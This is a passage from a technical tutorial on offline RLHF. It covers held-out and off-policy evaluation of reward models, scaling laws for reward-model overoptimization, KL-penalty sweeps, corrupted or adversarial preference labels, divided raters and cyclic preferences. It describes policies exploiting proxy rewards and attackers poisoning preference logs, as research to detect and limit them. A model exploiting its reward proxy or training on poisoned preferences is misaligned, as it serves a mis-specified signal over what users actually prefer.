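Comparisons held out from the same log usually can't do this. Suppose the company sets aside 100 of its 1,000 pairs. The two answers differ only in safety in about 99 of them and only in length in one, and they don't differ in whether they mention a cleaner in any of them. Changing the cleaner weight from −5 to 5 therefore changes no prediction on these pairs. A reward model that leads the policy to mention a cleaner in every answer has the same held-out accuracy and likelihood as one that leads it never to mention cleaners.

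Held-out records measure the average error on the kind of pairs the log contains. The estimate of a policy's value can be wrong by that error multiplied by the policy's coverage coefficient, and a held-out score gives no information about the coefficient. Adding more held-out records of the same kind only makes the measurement of average error more precise.

Public benchmarks have a related problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. If these differ a lot from the benchmark's pairs, accuracy on the benchmark may be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its scores are a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, but that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good results from reinforcement learning.

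*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns individual users' preferences, reports a weaker link between reward models' benchmark scores and the performance of the policies they produce. For personalised versions of two existing datasets, the Spearman correlation is 0.09 for both with best-of-N, and 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO. The new benchmark's correlations are higher, at 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO, but still too low for choosing a reward model on its score alone.

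### Estimating a policy's value from the old log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from data that another policy produced. In the simplest case for comparisons, π₀ produced both answers in each record independently. The new policy's win rate against π₀ is then approximately

average over the log of [ π(a₁|s) / π₀(a₁|s) ] × y

where y is 1 if the rater preferred a₁. Answers that the new policy gives twice as often count double. The estimate needs no reward model, and it is unbiased if π₀ sometimes gives every answer that π gives.

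The difficulty is the variance of the weights, which equals the chi-squared divergence between the policies. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) uses the same divergence to control importance-weighted estimates from scored data. Roughly, n logged records are as informative as n/M(π) records from the new policy, where M(π) is the mean density ratio. If an answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, M(π) is about 250, so 1,000 records are as informative as about four. In 37% of such logs, the answer never appears as a₁. All the weights are then about 0.5, and the estimated win rate can't exceed 50% even if the new policy wins every time. The company can detect this by checking whether the weights average about 1.

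Long texts make the problem worse because the ratios multiply across tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer has a weight of about 17,000.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies several estimators for rankings of K answers. It defines a policy's value as the probability that the policy lists the raters' favourite answer first.

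- The direct method fits a reward model and averages its predictions over the new policy's answers. It has low variance but repeats the reward model's mistakes, so it is no check on a policy trained with that model.
- Inverse propensity scoring reweights the logged lists, as above.
- The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds a reweighted average of its errors on the log. It is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are correct.
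- Set-based versions ignore the order in which the logging policy listed the answers, since that order doesn't affect raters under the Plackett–Luce model. Seven answers have 5,040 orders but form only one set, so if raters rank all seven, every weight is 1.

In simulations with seven possible answers and a correctly specified reward model, the set-based doubly robust estimator had the smallest error, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator. The policies tested were random perturbations of the logging policy. For language models, Bhargava and colleagues suggest using only the most frequent answers to each prompt, because the weights require probabilities normalised over all the alternatives.

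*Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) presents what may be the first theoretical guarantee for evaluating policies from human preferences, with error bounds that match those for observed rewards.

Reweighting the log cannot evaluate the policy that mentions cleaners, because the log contains no answers that mention them. The doubly robust estimator has no logged errors with which to correct the reward model on those answers, so its estimate for them comes entirely from that model. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for policies close to the logging policy, which need testing least.

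### Fresh comparisons kept for testing

The most direct test is to collect a small number of new comparisons and never train on them. The company draws new prompts, answers each with both the new policy and the current assistant, and shows the answers to raters in random order. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. A true win rate of 55% is two standard errors above an even split, so a test that requires a gap of that size detects it only about half the time. Detecting a true win rate of 52% equally often takes about 2,500 comparisons.

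If developers use a test set to choose among policies, it will tend to overstate the win rate of the one they choose. For example, if five policies are equally good and their test errors are independent, the one with the highest measured win rate will appear about 2.9 points better than it is, on average. The same selection effect misleads a greedy learner. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the policy with one set of comparisons and measuring its win rate with another.

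### Simulation with a known reward

Fresh comparisons from people are expensive, and studying overoptimization takes a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. Their protocol, which many later studies copy, works as follows:

1. Take a fixed reward model as the true reward. They used the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT.
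2. Use it to label pairs of answers. They labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and held out 10%.
3. Train smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling.
5. Score the policy's answers with the gold model.

The proxy reward kept rising during optimisation, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

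- best-of-N: R = d (a − b d)
- PPO: R = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. It can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

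Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes instead of one made no difference to the gold reward, while four times as much data helped substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss were equally robust. Held-out loss may therefore be useful for comparing reward models trained on similar logs, but it doesn't show how far to optimise against them.

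In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence from the initial policy. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result fits the theory in which a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but is a poor measure of uncertainty.

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy reward, but more slowly, and half as fast if the noise and the gold reward have equal variance. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other form or that something else also contributes. One possibility is that errors grow as a policy moves away from the logged answers.

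Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4 and finds that the PPO formula fits DPO and similar methods well. The formula's typical error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### Results with newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the protocol with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the log's size from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each log size, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

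This peak grew very slowly, roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log n). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √n. Log n explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result, but √(log n) fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, although the fits were somewhat looser.

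Their theory gives a bound on the gain in true reward over the initial policy:

gain ≤ τ √( 2 × the smaller of k and log(1 + 2pn) )

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, k is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because a policy can't select strongly for reward without moving away from π₀. The second holds because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and the learner can at best pick the best relevant one.

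Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence budget that grows like log(pn). A company could lower β until the trained policy's divergence reaches the budget. But p is unknown, and with 300,000 comparisons, log(pn) is 12.6 if p = 1 and 8.0 if p = 0.01. The experiments reached a divergence of only about 8, so they don't test the larger value.

The model behind the bound also assumes that responses have independent rewards, so the log contains no information about answers outside it. Its matching guarantee assumes that the designer can choose the pairs, but a fixed log may cover good answers much worse. The budget is best used as a starting point for a search. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

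Comparing average rewards can also miss the start of overoptimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that mean proxy and gold rewards don't show disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which have more influence on training. It therefore compares the full distributions of the two rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions at regular points during training.

### Signs of too little and too much pessimism

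The table shows invented results from a sweep over β, the weight of a KL penalty. The predicted win rate is σ(estimated gain), which follows from the Bradley–Terry model if the gain is the same on every prompt. The tested win rate comes from 400 new comparisons with the current assistant.

| β | KL divergence from π₀ | Estimated gain | Predicted win rate | Tested win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52% | 51% |
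| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 59% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.90 | 71% | 60% |
| 0.03 | 15 | 1.60 | 83% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 45 | 2.10 | 89% | 45% |

Below β = 0.1, the estimated gain keeps rising while the tested win rate falls, the clearest sign of too little pessimism. The gap between predicted and tested win rates gives an earlier warning, because it widens before the tested rate starts to fall. Another warning is that reward models trained on the same log with different random seeds produce policies with very different answers, because the policies then depend on the optimiser's starting point where the log doesn't determine the answer.

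At β = 1, the policy is almost the same as π₀ and wins about half its comparisons. Too much pessimism produces this result, but so can a log with no useful information. Lowering β helps distinguish the two causes. Here, lowering it raises the tested win rate, so the penalty was too strong. The company can also shuffle the raters' choices at random and train again. If the policy barely changes, the penalty outweighs the preferences.

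The test can't reliably distinguish β = 0.1 from β = 0.03, because the difference between 60% and 56% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The larger weight is therefore the safer choice. The company should then measure that policy's win rate on another 400 comparisons. Choosing the weight and measuring the final policy take 2,400 comparisons in total, which is a small addition to a log of 60,000 but more than twice the size of the company's log of 1,000. For a log that small, it would take fewer new comparisons to set the radius by redrawing the raters' choices and use fresh comparisons only for the final policy.

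## When the comparison model is wrong

A confidence set accounts for the error from having a limited number of comparisons, but the theorems behind it assume that some reward function in the learner's class gives the right probability for every choice. If none does, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges as the log grows to the function whose predictions best fit the recorded choices. The confidence set shrinks around that function and can exclude every reward function that would lead to a good policy, in which case more data won't correct a pessimistic learner's mistake.

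### Wrong labels

Suppose one label in ten, chosen at random, is wrong. A response that should win with probability p then wins with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is closer to one half. The learner estimates a reward gap of 3 as 1.83, and a gap of 0.9 as 0.70. Large gaps shrink by a larger proportion than small ones, which can reverse a choice. Say raters value a unit of safety at 3 and a unit of brevity at 0.9, and each logged pair differs by one unit of one or the other. An answer that is one unit safer is actually 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 better than an answer that is three units shorter, but the learner estimates the difference as 1.83 − 2.11 = −0.28. With enough data, the confidence set contains only values near −0.28, so pessimism doesn't prevent the mistake.

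If the errors are random and the company knows their rate, it can replace p with 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) in the likelihood. The estimates then converge to the true weights, but this takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons for evenly matched pairs and about 4 times as many for pairs with a gap of 3.

Errors that follow a pattern are harder to handle. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who sees the whole log and can alter the features and labels of any records, up to a share ε of the log. The attacker can therefore target a feature that few records measure. Only 10 of the company's 1,000 pairs measure length, so altering 1% of the log is enough to reverse all the evidence about length.

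No method can fully undo the effect of altered records. Suppose a share q of the log compares two answers, and one is better by a small gap g. Reversing which answer is better changes each answer's share of wins in these comparisons by about g/2, so an attacker can make one case look like the other by altering a share qg/2 of the log. An attacker who can alter a share ε can therefore hide which answer is better when the gap is 2ε/q, and every method then loses at least ε/q on average in one of the two cases. If half the log compares these two answers and the attacker alters 1% of the records, that loss is 0.02, however large n is.

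Mandal and colleagues fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the fraction ε of records that fit worst. Their algorithm keeps the records most probable under the current weights, refits the weights to those records, and repeats until the likelihood improves by less than ε². Because the attacker may also have altered features, the algorithm rescales them before fitting, using a robust estimate of their covariance, and filters out the outliers.

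The next table shows the effect of trimming ten records when 100 raters compare blotting with bleach.

| Raters who truly prefer blotting | Labels altered | Estimate from true labels | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 wins become losses | 4.60 | 2.09 | 4.49 |
| 73 | 10 wins become losses | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 73 | 10 losses become wins | 0.99 | 1.59 | 2.47 |
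| 73 | None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.46 |

Trimming works well when nearly all raters agree, because a false label then stands out. When raters are divided, it removes genuine minority choices and exaggerates the majority's preference, even if the log contains no false labels.

For the policy step, Mandal and colleagues widen the confidence set and choose pessimistically over it. The loss that remains in their bounds for large n depends on coverage. If the log covers every direction well, this loss is nearly proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the log. If the log covers only the difference between the target policy and a logging policy, the bound is of order ε^(1/4), partly because the algorithm estimates gradients from noisy policy values. Under an additional coverage condition on the target policy, a different algorithm improves this to √ε. Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% reduces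 the three bounds by factors of about 100, 3 and 10.

The √ε comes from the widened set, whose slack includes a term of 6εH√d per record, where H is the number of steps. This term doesn't shrink as the log grows. Since the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its peak, a slack proportional to ε allows reward errors proportional to √ε. For a single pair with one feature and 73% of raters preferring blotting, the set extends down to a gap of 0.25 at ε = 1% and includes zero at ε = 2%. But altering 2% of the labels can change the share by only two points, so the true gap must be at least 0.90, and much of the caution comes from the analysis rather than the attack.

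The method also requires an upper bound on ε as an input, and the theory covers only linear rewards and transitions. Mandal and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid world and left language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same problem with several agents.

### Raters who want different things

Labels can also mislead when every rater answers honestly. Suppose half the raters prefer short answers by a gap of 2 and the other half prefer detailed answers by the same gap. Short answers win half the time, so the fitted gap is zero even though no rater is indifferent. If 60% of raters prefer short answers, those answers win 57.6% of comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.31. A long log gives a narrow confidence set around 0.31, although every rater's gap is either 2 or −2.

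The pooled estimate can even have the opposite sign from the average reward gap. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a strong-smelling cleaner by 1 unit of reward, while the other 20% have asthma and prefer the alternative by 5. The average gap is −0.2, so recommending the cleaner lowers average reward. But the cleaner wins 58.6% of comparisons, and its fitted advantage is 0.35. Each comparison counts as one win however strongly the rater feels, so a small group with strong preferences has too little influence on the fit.

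If each rater makes one comparison, the log can't reveal an even split like the one over length, because universal indifference would produce the same data. The company needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them. Liu and colleagues use such a log to learn a policy for one target rater. They assume that raters fall into unknown groups with the same weights within each group, and their algorithm works as follows:

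1. Fit a weight vector to each rater's own comparisons, with an error radius proportional to 1/√λᵤ, where λᵤ is essentially the smallest eigenvalue of nΣ for that rater.
2. Link two raters if the distance between their fitted vectors, plus a multiple of their two radii, is below a threshold γ̂.
3. Pool the target rater's comparisons with those of the linked raters, refit, and choose the policy with the best lower confidence bound.

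A larger threshold brings in more data but also more raters who disagree with the target. If every log covers all directions evenly, the bound on the loss is proportional to

√(1/N) + γ̂√η

where N is the number of pooled comparisons and η is the share from raters with different weights. With N = 10,000, γ̂ = 0.5 and η = 10%, the noise term is 0.01 and the bias term is 0.16. More data of the same mix shrinks only the noise. If γ̂ is no larger than the true distance between groups, the bias disappears with high probability, but the algorithm then links fewer raters.

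The coverage condition applies to each rater separately. The algorithm can't safely link two raters unless each rater's log covers every direction, even those unrelated to their disagreement. No rater in the company's log compared an answer that mentions a cleaner with one that doesn't, so every radius stays large and the algorithm links no raters. Pooling can improve the estimate in a direction that the target rater's own log covers weakly, but not in one that it doesn't cover at all.

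The published radius is also very conservative. For 100 raters, three evenly covered features with one-unit differences, δ = 0.05, a regularisation of 1 and γ̂ = 1, linking two identical raters takes about 200,000 comparisons from each. A practical version needs a much smaller radius than the theorem justifies. In their offline experiments, Liu and colleagues report suboptimality 61% lower than with k-means clustering and 80% lower than with a density-based method.

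Clustering gives each group its own policy, so the company must also know which group a customer belongs to. If it doesn't, it has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences, and the comparisons don't determine those weights.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Disagreement can leave a population with no reward function at all. Dudík and colleagues point out that a population's preferences can be intransitive even if every individual's are transitive. Suppose three equally large groups rank three stain treatments, from best to worst:

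- blotting, baking soda, white wine
- baking soda, white wine, blotting
- white wine, blotting, baking soda

Two thirds of raters prefer blotting to soda, two thirds prefer soda to wine, and two thirds prefer wine to blotting. No assignment of rewards to the three options can reproduce this cycle. If the log compares each pair equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward, so the fitted model predicts an even split for every pair.

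The learner then needs a goal that doesn't depend on rewards. Define the margin of response a over response b as

ℓ(a,b) = 2 P(a beats b) − 1

A win rate of two thirds is a margin of 1/3. Dudík and colleagues define a von Neumann winner as a policy, possibly randomized, whose average margin against every other policy is at least zero. Huang and colleagues call it the minimax winner. One always exists, because choosing responses to win comparisons is a symmetric zero-sum game, in which each player can guarantee at least an even result on average. In the cycle, the von Neumann winner recommends each treatment a third of the time. If one response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always chooses it.

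The Borda winner, the response with the highest average win rate against the others, would be a simpler goal, but adding an identical copy of a response can change it, and a large class of policies may contain many copies.

The usual measure of loss is the duality gap, which for preferences is twice the margin of the strongest challenger. A policy that always recommends blotting loses to wine by a margin of 1/3, so its duality gap is 2/3. The gap depends only on how often each option wins, not on how much better the winner is. In the asthma example, the strong-smelling cleaner is the von Neumann winner even though it lowers average reward.

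### A cycle with one comparison missing

Suppose the log compares blotting with soda and soda with wine, but never wine with blotting. The Bradley–Terry model fits this log perfectly. It puts blotting 0.69 above soda and soda 0.69 above wine, so it predicts that blotting beats wine 80% of the time. If the cycle is real, blotting wins only 33% of the time. Testing the model on held-out records from the same log can't reveal the error, because those records don't compare wine with blotting either.

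Without the Bradley–Terry model, the log puts no limit on the missing margin. The table shows how often the strongest challenger beats each of five policies.

| Policy | Wine beats blotting 2/3 of the time | Blotting beats wine 2/3 of the time | Worst case over all possible margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blotting | 66.7% | 50% | 100% |
| Always soda | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Each a third of the time | 50% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
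| Blotting 2/3, soda 1/3 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| Blotting 40%, soda 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The log looks the same in both cases with a margin of 1/3, and no policy keeps the challenger below 55.6% in both, however large n is. A fully pessimistic learner chooses the last policy, which mostly picks soda because soda is the only response for which the log has comparisons with both others, even though raters prefer blotting to soda.

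When a reward exists, single-policy coverage is enough for a pessimistic learner. Under general preferences, the quality of a policy depends on its challenger, so the log must include comparisons between the winner and every challenger. If one response out of ten beats all the others, the nine pairs that include it are enough to establish this, without the other 36.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

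In the cycle, the missing pair consists of two responses that the winner itself uses, so one could object that the log doesn't properly cover the winner. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, rule out this explanation. In their example, player A tries to maximise the payoff and player B tries to minimise it:

| | B chooses b₁ | B chooses b₂ |
|---|---|---|
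| A chooses a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A chooses a₂ | 0 or 1, missing from the log | 0.75 |

The equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching alone, is (a₁, b₁) if the missing payoff is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. The log covers both pairs, but every method still has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games, no matter how much data it has.

Cui and Du prove that the log must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the opponent, and that this condition, which they call unilateral concentration, is also sufficient. Their algorithm uses a separate pessimistic estimate for each player, and for a one-step game its duality gap shrinks like √(C·A·B/n), up to logarithmic factors. A and B are the players' numbers of actions. C is the largest ratio of how often an equilibrium strategy and any opposing strategy together produce an action pair to how often the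 log contains that pair.

Unlike these games, preferences have a symmetry, since swapping two responses must reverse the sign of the margin. Huang and colleagues show that this symmetry doesn't help. In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 tie with one another, and the two versions of the problem differ only in how these responses do against response 4. In the first version, response 1 ties with it, response 2 always loses and response 3 always wins. In the second, response 2 ties with it and responses 1 and 3 always lose. Always giving response 1 is therefore a winner in the first version, and always giving response 2 is a winner in the second. A log made up equally of responses 1 and 2 covers both policies well but contains only ties in either version. By the theorem, the unavoidable duality gap is at least 1/8 for every n. A direct calculation for this example gives 1/2, which means that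 some challenger wins at least 62.5% of the time.

### Learning when the log covers the challengers

Huang and colleagues also adapt chi-squared preference optimization to general preferences. The learner first fits a model of the margins to the log by least squares. It then improves a policy over many rounds, using each response's predicted margin against the current policy as its reward, with a chi-squared and KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The final policy follows the policy from a randomly chosen round.

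The guarantee requires that some challenger within a chi-squared divergence of C from the reference policy does nearly as well against the learned policy as the strongest challenger does, so the log need not cover every challenger. The statistical part of the bound is proportional to C/√n, so keeping it the same when C is five times as large takes 25 times as many comparisons. When rewards exist, the corresponding bound grows only with the square root of the comparator's mean density ratio, and a fivefold increase in that ratio takes five times as many. The class of margin models must also contain the true margins, so the method can still fail if its preference model is wrong, even though it doesn't assume a reward.

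*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves a related guarantee for a pessimistic learner with a KL penalty. Its bound depends on how well the log covers the target policy against every challenger. According to the paper, logs for language models probably don't meet this condition. It cites a training run in which the average density ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A restricted class of preference models can reduce the coverage needed, but only if it correctly predicts comparisons that the log doesn't contain.
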